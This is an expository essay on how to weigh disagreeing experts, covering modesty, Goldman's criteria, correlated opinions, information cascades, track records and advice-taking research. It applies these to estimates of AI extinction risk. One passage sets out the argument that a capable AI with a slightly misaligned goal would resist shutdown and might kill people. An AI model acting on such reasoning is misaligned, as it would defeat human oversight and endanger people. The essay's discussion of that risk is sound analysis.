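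You can trust Geoff less without violating Independence, because you can set aside everything you think about sleeping pills and still know, from trials of other remedies, that homeopathy doesn't work. But you can't trust Hilda less simply because she thinks the pills work and you don't. The same test helps with AI. Suppose a researcher dismisses extinction by arguing that a program can only do what a programmer has written into it. Whatever you think about extinction, you can check this against how machine-learning systems learn, and trust the researcher less if it is wrong. Suppose another researcher says that people would notice a dangerous system in time and switch it off. You may find this naive, but whether it is naive is a large part of the dispute, so it is a much weaker reason to distrust the researcher.

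In a public discussion between Lewis and Habryka (2018), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, defended giving weight to people whose methods you can see. His example was whether Iraq had chemical or nuclear weapons. You may know that experts have taken both sides but not how they reached their views. If a friend who reasons well then shows you how he reached his, Habryka thinks you should sometimes shift your view a long way towards his. Lewis answered that a professor of Middle Eastern security would presumably also give you reasons if you asked. He added that you would hardly change your view if a stranger said he had searched the internet for two hours and decided there were no weapons, and that you shouldn't change it any more if you had done the search yourself. Habryka's argument is strongest when you have looked at both sides' reasoning, so it gives less support to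 a student who has read the friend's arguments in full but only the critics' conclusions.

### Yudkowsky against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects modesty altogether. He thinks it depends on what he calls Rule M. Under this rule, you consider everyone who believes they have an unusually good way of forming beliefs, including religious believers of every kind, cranks and people trained in probability, and you assume you are wrong as often as the group as a whole. You may not appeal to whatever makes your own method different, because most of the others think theirs is different too.

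Yudkowsky offers two cases in which the rule gives absurd results. If about a third of the moments when people do not think they are dreaming occur in dreams, then under Rule M you should be 33% confident that you are asleep now. The first superintelligent machine should likewise conclude that it is probably a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since everyone who has so far believed themselves to be far cleverer than any human has been wrong. He thinks the mistake in both cases is to throw away evidence, when probability theory requires you to use everything you know. You can tell that you are awake, even if a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming. Similarly, if you have studied common errors of reasoning and practised correcting them, you should ask how accurate people who have done that are, not how accurate people are who merely think well of their own methods.

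He is right that Rule M is a bad rule, but Lewis doesn't hold it. Lewis told Habryka that he would take a community's views much more seriously if tests showed that it was full of superforecasters. They disagree about which details are good evidence. For most people, being awake is very unlike dreaming. Having read about biases is a much weaker sign, since many people who are wrong have read about them too. Suppose that 10% of people who overrule the experts on some technical question are right. If having read about biases is one and a half times as common among those people as among the rest, then having done so raises your own chance of being right to about 14%. To reach 50%, you would need some feature that is nine times as common among the people who are right. (These figures are also invented.)

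Yudkowsky once asked someone defending a modest rule why he did not believe in God, as most people do. The man said "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that once you let yourself say this about anything, you are using your own discretion about when to trust yourself, and are no longer modest. Lewis answers that he gives the existence of God a probability of about 10%. He mostly discounts the number of believers, because they did not reach their belief independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because religious people may be more likely to enter that field. And he gives weight to the tendency of intelligent and well-informed people to be atheists. This is a real answer, but Lewis had to decide on each of these adjustments himself, and he admits that such decisions leave room to fudge the result.

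Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore costs they cannot recover. He spent a couple of months writing a script for a class, while she wanted to improvise the class and see what happened. His script failed miserably. She had heard and understood his reasons when she disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than her at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he has hesitated to disagree with her since. He thinks anyone going by reputation at the time would have backed him. He learned whom to trust by tracking how disagreements turned out, as Elga's rule for everyday cases would recommend. But he could do so only because the class gave a result within months, and the disagreement about extinction offers nothing similar.

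### Predicting where experts go wrong

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of a short book, Yudkowsky (2017) recommends asking whether anyone had a reason to get the answer right, instead of defaulting to modesty. He gives the example of a $20 note. On a quiet street, it is worth picking up. If it has lain on the floor of a busy railway station for hours, it is probably fake or stuck to the ground, because otherwise somebody would have taken it. He thinks similar reasoning applies to the prices of heavily traded shares. Anyone who finds an error in them can make a fortune by correcting it, so he accepts the market's prices over his own impressions. He does not extend this trust to central banks such as the Bank of Japan, because nobody there earns more for getting policy right and no outsider can profit by fixing a mistake.

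Yudkowsky treats much of medicine the same way. His wife had severe winter depression, and a small light box had not helped her. He found no published studies of much brighter light, but he did not infer that doctors had tried it and found it ineffective. He spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and her symptoms mostly went away. One recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works in general, but trying it was cheap, and the lack of studies was a poor reason not to. He makes the same argument about AI before 2015, when many people worked on making systems more capable and almost nobody worked on making their goals safe. In his view, the lack of academic work on safe goals did not show that there was no useful work to do.

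This kind of analysis can explain why experts neglected a question, but it doesn't show what the answer is. It is also easy to do badly. In the comments on *Inadequacy and Modesty*, one reader described a plan to fly new iPhones to Argentina and resell them. He had a good explanation for why the opportunity was still there: few people both speak fluent Spanish and will queue outside a shop at 3 a.m. A reader from Argentina replied that import duties, taxes and customs fees probably wiped out the profit. Another reader suspected that smugglers were already doing it.

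### Lewis's replies

Lewis thinks people who have found a flaw in the experts usually forget to ask, "How are you better?" If economists have a poor record of prediction, you are only level with them on that point unless your own record is better, and they still know more economics than you. If politics biases economists, it probably biases amateurs too. Even a flaw that only the experts have may not make your judgment better than theirs. Drug companies distort research to sell their products, but it is easier to produce good results for a drug that works, so their studies can still be a better guide than a well-read layperson.

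Lewis points out that even if you show you are better than one group of experts, another group may still be better than you. If academic philosophers were too compromised on consciousness for anyone to defer to them, the people to defer to would be intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it a great deal. If they don't share your confidence, you have little reason to keep it. He makes a similar point about neglected questions. Most public health experts know a lot about smoking and much less about nicotine itself, but a few specialists elsewhere probably know nicotine well, and catching up with them would take considerable effort.

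A critic may instead claim to know something the experts do not. The test, again, is to show it to them, and if they barely change their views, Lewis says the critic should think less of it. Insisting that the experts cannot understand the critic, or are prejudiced against outsiders, is a suspiciously convenient way to explain away the result.

He is especially critical of people who think one simple argument refutes a whole field. A student in an introductory economics class may learn that a minimum wage puts people out of work when their labour is worth less than the minimum, and decide that settles the matter. But a poll of 38 leading American economists found them divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment, and overall they leaned in favour of having one. They all know the student's argument, so they presumably know something the student does not.

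Yudkowsky may have been put to something like Lewis's test. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers once sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to about half a dozen leading specialists, none of whom was impressed. This is some evidence against the paper, though the report is second-hand and from memory, it covers only a few people, and nobody knows how carefully they read the paper. The same commenter noted that people who question Yudkowsky's confidence about quantum physics are often told to read his essays on it. If the essays persuade you, you are only in the position he was in, with an argument that seems right to you but that many physicists don't accept.

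### Whether modesty defeats itself

If you should defer to the experts about everything, you should also defer to them about how to respond to disagreement. Lewis concedes that only a minority of the people he might consult on this, including philosophers who specialise in knowledge and belief, hold views like his. It seems to follow that a modest person should stop being modest. Philosophers have debated this problem at some length. Littlejohn (2014), for example, wrote *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat* in reply to an article on it by Jonathan Matheson. The problem is worst for Lewis's extreme version of modesty, since Christensen reports that many recent writers accept the weaker claim that disagreement can require at least some change of mind.

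Lewis offers what he calls incomplete defences. His opponents may mean only that you are entitled to keep your opinion, not that keeping it will make you more accurate. Kelly's argument about 0.7 and a slightly lower figure could be read this way. But Lewis recognises that this helps him only a little, because a modest person should also ask the experts whether accuracy is what matters.

His broader defence is that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Suppose you hold the milder view that peers deserve some weight, and you discover that most philosophers would give them none. You should then give peers a little less weight. But applying this weaker rule to the same disagreement changes the rule again, and the process may never settle. You could avoid the problem by ignoring your peers completely. But then, if you thought the rubbish collection was on Thursday and saw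 on Tuesday that all your neighbours had put their bins out, you would have no reason even to check. Lewis adds that self-defeat would only show that people should not believe in modesty, not that it is false.

Lewis ends up saying that we should be modest about everything except modesty itself. He admits that this exemption is inelegant, but it may have a more serious problem. On the exempted question, he backs his own reading of the arguments against most of the experts, which he tells other people not to do, and he has no record to show that he is better at this question than they are. The case for deferring on ordinary questions still holds, because Oliver still gets a better score by averaging, but nobody can defer about everything. Lewis accepts this, and says that you have to start with some ideas of your own about what makes people reliable, which you can revise later with the help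 of the people you have come to trust.

### An argument that most machine-learning researchers have not studied

People who worry about extinction often argue as follows. Whatever goal an AI system has, it is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources. A system much more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, would therefore have a reason to stop people from interfering, and might kill them in the process. Suppose that most machine-learning researchers have never studied this argument, and that as a group they put the chance of extinction at 5%. You have studied it, and your impression is 40%. (Both figures are invented.)

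Yudkowsky would say the researchers' low estimate is not much evidence that they have found a flaw in this argument. Machine-learning careers mostly reward people for building systems that perform better, and hardly anyone gets a job or a prize for checking an argument about machines that don't exist yet. Lewis would ask why your judgment of the argument is any more reliable than theirs. You may have heard it from people you admire, and people who think it silly seldom write a careful reply, so you have probably read better versions of the case for it than of the case against. People who have studied the argument, including safety researchers and academic critics, disagree about it, so if you say 40%, you are taking one side in a dispute between people who know more than you.

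You could check whether the researchers have overlooked the argument by asking some of them to state it. Any who say it assumes that machines will become conscious or hate us are thinking of a different argument, because it assumes neither. A better test would be to choose researchers at random, record the probability each gives to extinction from AI, pay them to read the argument together with the best reply to it, and ask them again a few months later. The choice should be random because volunteers are likely to be people who already find the subject interesting, and the reply should be included because a well-written bad argument can also change people's minds. If their probabilities are much higher months later, they had probably overlooked something important.

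If the researchers had considered the argument and rejected it, they could state it in a form that its defenders accept, and say which step they deny and why. They might say that trained systems do not pursue a single goal so relentlessly, or that developers will find and fix such problems in weaker systems first. Their probabilities would hardly change after the reading. If many of them independently named the same flaw, that would be serious evidence against the argument, even if you couldn't see the flaw yourself.

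A researcher may also have glanced at the argument, thought it absurd and stopped reading. How much that dismissal counts as evidence depends on the field. Lewis and Habryka agreed that if someone claims to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a famous conjecture about infinite sets, you can dismiss the claim without reading the proof, because mathematicians have already shown that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Habryka thought international politics was different, since he knew of no large group of experts who reliably got such questions right. AI extinction risk is more like international politics in this respect, so a researcher's quick dismissal is only weak evidence against the argument.

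Suppose somebody runs the experiment, and the researchers' average rises from 5% to 8%. If you were deferring to them on everything except this argument, your all-things-considered view should now be near 8%, however decisive you find the argument. If their average rises to 30%, you were right that they had missed something, and the 5% average among colleagues who have not read the argument is a poor guide. Without such an experiment, you have to guess the result. Lewis warns that people overrate their favourite arguments, which is a reason to guess low.

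Lewis also describes a compromise that relies more on your own reading. You use it to work out which smaller questions the answer depends on, then defer to the relevant experts on each. He gives the example of astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build a machine to produce it. Similarly, the student could defer to machine-learning researchers on how training shapes a system's behaviour, and to people who study companies and governments on whether anyone would shut down a profitable system that had started to misbehave.

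## How to compare rival expert groups from the outside

Deferring to specialists on the smaller questions doesn't help when two groups of specialists contradict each other on the same one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and must decide before there is time to become an expert. The novice therefore has to assess the experts without relying on any view of the question they disagree about.

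Goldman compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. He suggests five similar checks on experts: how they perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

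### Debates and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only a specialist can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if an outsider can check it. Most of what experts tell each other in a dispute is esoteric, but he thinks an outsider can still learn something from the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly they answer, because a good coach can teach both.

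You could keep this sort of tally on AI extinction by reading why safety researchers think a system might resist being switched off, then checking which critics reply and whether the researchers answer them. But you can't tell whether the answers are any good. Safety researchers would score well even if they were wrong, because they have spent far more time on the debate than most of their critics.

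In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that debating skill deserves much weight in judging experts, since a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better. He is equally doubtful about teaching skill, because people have successfully taught astrology, alchemy and phrenology.

Credentials are easier to check. Goldman treats a degree or a professional post as a certificate from earlier experts that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Credentials can show that someone understands machine learning or knows the AI safety literature. But no university or professional body can certify that anyone is good at estimating the chance of extinction from AI, because no examiner knows what that chance is.

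Credentials also reflect an expert's past work, not necessarily their current judgment. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts can mislead because researchers often cite a paper for being controversial. If you ask eminent people which experts to trust, you first have to decide which eminent people to ask.

### Whether supporters add anything

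Goldman argues that it can be a mistake to side with whichever group is larger. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, you learn nothing more about the question by polling his followers. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible when you hear it from a fourth person who got it from the same source as the first three.

He supports this with probability theory. Suppose an expert X says that some claim H is true. How far this should move you depends on a ratio:

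P(X says H | H is true) / P(X says H | H is false)

You multiply your odds on H by this number. If a second expert, Y, then agrees with X, you multiply them again by:

P(Y says H | X says H, and H is true) / P(Y says H | X says H, and H is false)

If Y would agree with X whatever the truth, the top and bottom of the second ratio are equal, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change your odds. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time but is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector.

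For example, take the wood with 30% oaks again, and suppose Beatrice says "oak" for 80% of the oaks and 20% of the other trees. If she says a certain tree is an oak, your probability should rise from 30% to 63%. Now suppose Charlie also says it is an oak. If he repeats whatever Beatrice says, your probability should stay at 63%. If he is as accurate as she is and his mistakes are unrelated to hers, it should rise to 87%. If he listens to Beatrice and then looks for himself, agreeing 95% of the time when she is right to say "oak" and 70% of the time when she is wrong, it should rise to 70%.

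Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add support for the first expert's view. She may have reached the same view by a separate route, such as her own experiment. Or she may have started from the first expert's reasons, thought of objections he never considered, and concluded that those objections fail. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts are connected could assume that their opinions are independent. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field often share influences. He adds that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each side forms its beliefs would have no reason to switch to the creationist side.

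Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers, or siding with the larger group of experts, is often a bad idea, but he argues that dependent opinions can add evidence. He thinks the formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

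A blind follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose you think Beatrice is equally likely to be as good as described above or to be tossing a coin. If she says "oak", your probability that the tree is an oak should be only 44%. You then learn that Charlie copies her. He knows nothing about trees, but he has watched many people identify them, and he is three times as likely to copy a good judge as a coin-tosser. This makes it 75% likely that Beatrice is good (before you count what she said about this tree), and your probability of an oak should rise to 53%. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, since Charlie is now more likely to agree with Beatrice when she is right than when she is wrong. So you can't dismiss people merely because they defer.

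Lewis complains that too many effective altruists follow a few admired people. Their trust is some evidence that those people are reliable if they carefully compared them with their critics first, but almost no evidence if they just believed what their friends believed. An outsider can ask them how they came to their view, though few who copied their friends will say so.

### How many independent opinions a group holds

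Most groups of experts are somewhere between a guru's followers and complete strangers. A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent opinions such a group is worth. Suppose there are *n* experts whose typical errors are the same size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If the variance of one expert's error (the square of its typical size) is σ², the variance of the error in their average is:

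σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* experts with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/m. If you set the two equal and solve for *m*, you get the effective number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

A thousand experts whose opinions have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 3.3 independent opinions, while ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to 6.9. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so once a group has a few dozen members, adding more hardly matters unless the correlation is very low.

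The smaller group's advantage depends on the formula's assumption that everyone is equally accurate. If the typical error in the group of ten is more than about 1.4 times that in the group of a thousand, the average of the thousand is more accurate. Comparing two real groups requires knowing how large their errors are and how correlated they are, and nobody can measure either for AI extinction.

As an outsider, you can look for signs that a group's opinions are highly correlated, such as members who trained in the same few places, work for the same employers, or cite the same handful of authors. You can also ask why they hold their view. If fifty researchers give the same reason for doubting that AI could cause extinction, they may be repeating one colleague's argument. If they give several unrelated reasons, they have probably done more of their own thinking. Wright (2024), in *The Value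 of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two meanings of independence, deciding for yourself and having a different perspective. He argues that both are valuable because they produce more varied criticism, which makes a group less likely to agree on something false.

Not every sign of dependence among a field's experts counts against the field, however. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that scientists have to rely on each other. Co-authors often couldn't do each other's work, and biologists accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. A machine-learning researcher who leaves the question of extinction to colleagues who have studied it may be behaving sensibly. But the evidence then comes from the colleagues, and the researcher's agreement adds to it only to the extent that the researcher chose them well.

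### A bias that everyone shares

Averaging works by cancelling errors in opposite directions, so it can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If every expert's estimate is too high by an amount *b*, on top of their individual errors, the expected squared error of the average is:

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Adding experts reduces the second term, individual error, but not the first, shared bias. Suppose the shared bias is 1 on the log-odds scale and the typical individual error is 1.5. One expert's typical total error is then 1.8. If individual errors are unrelated, the typical error of the experts' average is 1.01 with a hundred experts and still about 1 with a million. If the right answer given all the evidence is 10%, the million experts' average will be about 23%, or about 4% if the bias runs the other way. In both cases, asking more experts barely changes the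 average, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

The way people choose their careers could create this sort of bias. Suppose a large number of equally able people read the same introduction to the dangers of AI. They form different impressions, which centre on 10% and have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Everyone with an impression above 10% goes into AI safety, and everyone else goes to work on something else. If you then average each group's log-odds, you get about 27% for the safety researchers and 3% for the others. The two groups have the same ability and have read the same evidence, and they differ only because of how they sorted themselves. (The figures are invented.)

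People don't sort themselves this neatly, but those who doubt the danger are still less likely to become safety researchers, just as most people who doubted crypto never joined that field. Safety researchers would therefore mostly agree that the danger is serious even if it were not. This resembles Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, though here the agreement comes from who joined the field and doesn't require copying. The critics who write about AI extinction may be an unusual sample too, because people with mild doubts have little reason to publish them.

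None of this shows that safety researchers are wrong. If the danger is real, you would also expect the people who see it to work on it. But you can't treat the number of people in a field as evidence for the belief that led them to join it. You can learn more by asking them what probability they gave before they started and how it has changed. If they joined at 30% and years of study brought them down to 10%, the change is informative because selection can't explain it. The same is true of a rise from 10% to 30%. But you would also need to trace those who left, because people who stop believing in the danger are likely to find other work.

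### Careers and money

Money can also bias a field. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers were biased. But a novice who knew only who paid for each paper would still be right to treat the two groups of papers differently.

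People who build AI for a living have motives to think it safe. Their salaries, and often their shares, depend on their employer's growth, and few people want to believe that their own work might kill everyone. This would lower many machine-learning researchers' estimates of the risk. AI safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because their jobs and grants depend on funders taking the danger seriously. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win money, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

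AI companies also employ people who joined because they were worried about AI, and a company may benefit if the public thinks its systems are powerful enough to be dangerous. You can usually find out who employs an expert, and sometimes whether they own shares, but not how much this changes their estimate. You also can't assume that two groups' biases cancel out. If safety researchers' estimates are too high by 1.5 on the log-odds scale and company researchers' estimates are too low by 0.5, an equally weighted average is still too high by 0.5.

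Knowing an expert's interests is most useful when the expert speaks against them. In the cancer studies, unfavourable conclusions were nearly eight times rarer when a drug company paid, so an unfavourable conclusion in a company-funded study deserves more attention. The same goes for an employee with valuable shares who says the company's technology could cause extinction, or a safety researcher who says the risk is lower than they used to think.

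### What deference does to a group

Groups can also go wrong when every member reasons well. Economists have a model of this called an information cascade. People choose one after another between two answers. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and can see the earlier choices but not other people's clues. If the evidence from the earlier choices and their own clue is evenly balanced, they go with their clue.

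The first two people each follow their own clue. If they choose the same answer, the third should choose it too, whatever his own clue suggests, because their two clues outweigh his one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, so she is in the same position and follows too, as does everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

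The chance that the group ends up following a wrong answer is (1/3)² / ((1/3)² + (2/3)²), or one in five, and adding more people doesn't lower it. But if 101 people voted according to their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Coady uses cascades to show what is right in Goldman's principle. Once a cascade has started, each new person would make the same choice whatever their clue was, so you learn nothing from their agreement.

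The model assumes that people see only each other's choices, that their clues are equally good, and that nobody finds out the answer along the way. Experts who publish their reasons, or their own impressions as probabilities, reveal much more than their choices alone would, so the model fits better where people hear only conclusions. A busy researcher who hears that two admired colleagues think AI extinction is nonsense may never look into the question. The same could happen to a student whose two admired colleagues are terrified.

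Sharing the evidence itself doesn't always solve the problem. In a model that Kevin Zollman published in 2007, scientists try to learn which of two coins lands heads more often. In each round they toss whichever coin looks better so far, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Zollman found that groups with few connections were more likely to settle on the right coin than groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results. If the better coin lands tails unusually often for a while, a well-connected group may abandon it all at once, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

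Huang notes in *Track Records* that this depends on people giving up on the option that looks worse. That assumption is realistic for doctors, who don't want to give patients a treatment that seems inferior, but less so where testing either option costs about the same. AI safety researchers could do something similar if they dropped an approach after a few early failures. The model is less relevant to the probability of extinction, because people can keep examining the arguments on both sides whichever way they lean.

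### Track records, and a simulation of their limits

Goldman thinks a track record of being right may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can tell whether this is true, but on the day anyone there will be able to. If someone keeps making claims like this that turn out to be correct, you can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they know something you don't. You can then give some trust to the people they trained or recommend.

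An outsider can compare what members of each group predicted about AI, such as when a system would pass a certain exam, with what happened. Tournament organisers have scored some forecasts of this kind, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill at them carries over to forecasting extinction still applies.

The Slate Star Codex blog post *The General Factor Of Correctness* considers whether people who were right about one dispute are more likely to be right about an unrelated one. It warns against giving credit for agreeing with the experts, since anyone can score well by believing the consensus about everything. It suggests finding people who can beat the experts by counting only their departures from the consensus, adding a point for each one that was right and subtracting a point for each one that was wrong.

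The post describes a hypothetical economics profession split evenly between two theories. In 2005, 66% of the first theory's supporters and 33% of the second's accept a disputed claim about when people first settled the Americas, which archaeologists later confirm. Readers must decide how much this should make them favour the first theory. The same question applies to the two sides of the AI debate and their views on other subjects. The answer depends on how much good judgement carries over between subjects, and there is little evidence on that. In a survey of LessWrong readers, the blog's author found that better-calibrated respondents were slightly more worried about a near-term global catastrophe, but the correlation was only about 0.08, and he described his measure of calibration as very ad hoc.

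Luck can produce an impressive record too, especially if you choose whom to look at after the results are in. One commenter on the post describes a well-known fraud. A fraudster tells 500 people that a share price will rise and another 500 that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, splitting them in half the same way each round. After eight rounds, about four people think the fraudster has never been wrong. Similarly, if enough people make bold claims about AI, some will have spectacular records by chance, and you are most likely to hear about those people.

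Huang identifies two further difficulties for laypeople. They see very little of what an expert has believed over the years, because only a fraction of it is published. Even if they saw it all, they often wouldn't know enough to tell which beliefs were correct. The usual solution to both problems is to let experts judge each other and then trust whoever the other experts respect most. Huang built a computer simulation to test whether this would work if everyone had perfect access to everyone else's record.

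The simulated scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible answers: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates on the result, some with more random error than others. They then average their own view with the mean view of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses. The weight on their own view varies from 0% to 100%, and the share of colleagues they consult varies from the top 5% to the top half. In a comparison version, the scientists still rate each other on their records but never change their own views in response.

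Huang ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each. On average, scientists who learned from their most successful colleagues were less accurate than those who worked alone. Among those who learned from colleagues, the most respected scientists were also much less likely to be the most accurate.

She attributes this to early luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and the others move towards their views. Once everyone holds nearly the same view, their predictions are too similar for their records to show who is more accurate. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist predicts 70% while another predicts 72%. By a rough calculation, the first scientist would need nearly 6,000 tosses to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

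In one variation, the scientists listened to no one for the first 50 rounds. This greatly improved accuracy, and respect briefly tracked accuracy as well as it did in the comparison version. The link between the two weakened once opinions converged. In another variation, half of the scientists chose whom to consult at random, which stopped a few lucky people from dominating. This also helped, but less, because those scientists sometimes took advice from colleagues with poor records.

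The result depends on how the scientists learn. Huang contrasts this simulation with a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn the truth after every round, discover only slowly whom to trust, and can change how many others they consult. In that model, the most reliable people end up investigating for themselves, the rest listen to them, and track records work well. Huang's simulation therefore doesn't show that track records are useless, and Huang recognises that it can't be used to determine whether any real field has gone wrong in this way.

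The simulation weakens the case for trusting a field's most respected members, particularly in a young field with few settled predictions. Waiting was the best remedy there because the coin gave a new result in every round. Someone who waits before choosing an authority on AI will learn more about who can predict AI's abilities, but will get no result about extinction unless it happens.

### Levy's objection

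Levy accepts that Goldman's five checks are the right ones and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well takes expertise. To know how much weight a consensus deserves, you have to know whether the people in it depend on each other too much, and the right amount varies by field. To judge whether money has corrupted someone's work, you have to know how the work should have looked.

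Past success can be just as hard to judge. You can tell that your new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that you needed them. Levy also uses the example of the 2008 recession. One study estimated that it led to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, yet other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. If specialists still can't agree on what happened, an outsider has little hope of judging whose predictions were right.

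Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgement on another. Levy thinks a novice who tries to choose between rival experts is doing the same thing, with even less relevant knowledge. He says that in practice people use checks such as credentials and funding to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities, for example, trusts the people they appoint. Someone who starts by trusting bad sources can do the same checks just as conscientiously and end up further from the truth. He also suspects that these checks fail in exactly the disputes that last, because if they could settle those disputes, people would already have used them to do so. Watson (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

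This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to pick the right group with confidence, but it is weaker against someone who only wants a more accurate probability, because an imperfect check can still help. If you think two groups are equally likely to be the more reliable one, and then learn that one of them has a trait that is 1.5 times as likely to be found in the more reliable group, the probability that it is the more reliable one rises to 60%. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between existing answers may take less expertise than working one out yourself, because you can build on whatever both sides accept.

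He could answer that a novice often doesn't know whether the result of a check counts for or against an expert. A smooth debate performance might reflect knowledge or coaching, and close agreement might mean that the evidence is clear or that the experts have copied one another. He seems to be right about those two checks, but others are less ambiguous. A forecast that came true counts in favour of the person who made it, and a large shareholding is a reason for some caution about the owner's reassurances, even if you don't know how much weight to give either fact.

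Some of his hardest cases also involve deception, such as companies that paid for research to make the science on smoking or the climate look less certain than it was. An honest dispute is still hard for a novice to judge, as he says, but at least nobody has designed the evidence to mislead you. Both sides of the dispute about AI extinction have interests, which can be seen in companies' accounts and charities' grant lists, but we need not suppose that most people on either side are insincere.

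Extending your existing trust doesn't settle the question either, because if you start by trusting universities and leading scientists, you will find people you trust on both sides. You could give every group equal weight, but you would still have to decide which groups to include, and you would be judging that no group is more reliable than another. Equal weighting is still a sensible starting point, and if your checks are as weak as Levy thinks, they give you little reason to move far from it.

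Suppose, again with invented figures, that one group puts the chance of extinction at 5% and another puts it at 30%. If you average their log-odds with equal weights, you get 13%. If your checks lead you to give one group 60% of the weight and the other 40%, you get 11% or 16%, depending on which group you favour. A mistake about which group is better then changes your estimate by about five percentage points. If you had adopted one group's view outright, the same mistake would have changed it by 25 points.

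## Experiments on taking advice and judging arguments

Few people average opinions when they get the chance. Psychologists have studied what people do instead by asking participants to estimate some quantity, such as the number of calories in an orange, then showing them another person's estimate and asking for a final answer. If a participant starts at 60, the adviser says 80, and the participant ends at 66, the participant has moved 6 of the 20 calories towards the adviser, so the weight on the advice is 30%.

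Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) report in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* that this is also about the usual result. A simple average would give the advice a weight of 50%. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) named this habit of underweighting advice egocentric discounting, and later researchers have found it repeatedly.

The 30% weight is an average over people and questions, so it doesn't show how far people move on each one. In an experiment by Soll and Larrick (2009), people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, switched to the adviser's 10% of the time, and moved roughly halfway only 17.5% of the time. If you and the adviser are equally accurate and your errors are unrelated, always moving 30% of the way cuts your typical error by 24%, not much less than the 29% from averaging. Someone who ignores seven advisers and copies three also has an average weight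 of 30%, but gains nothing if the advisers are no better than they are.

The habit does more harm when the adviser is the better judge. In the earlier example, the friend's typical error was 1 and yours was 2. Copying her estimate would reduce your typical error to 1, while moving only 30% of the way towards it would reduce your error to 1.43, if your errors and hers were unrelated.

### When choosing beats averaging

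Choosing one estimate and ignoring the other can still be right. In Soll and Larrick's model, whether this works depends on how likely you are to spot the better estimate, how much better it is, and how often both estimates err on the same side. Averaging cancels part of the error when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but if both are too high, the average is off by the mean of their two errors.

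In a simplified version, the worse estimate is always *k* times as far from the truth as the better one, and the two fall on opposite sides of the truth in a share *b* of cases. Choosing then has a smaller average error than averaging only if your chance of picking the better estimate is greater than:

1/2 + b / (k − 1)

Suppose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth a quarter of the time. If the worse one is typically four times as far off as the better one, choosing one beats averaging them if you can pick the better one more than 58% of the time. If it is twice as far off, you need to be right more than 75% of the time. If it is one and a half times as far off, perfect picking does no better than averaging. So a student whose friend is far more accurate should take the friend's number, but someone comparing two expert groups of similar quality should average them. Soll and Larrick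 were surprised by how often averaging worked better.

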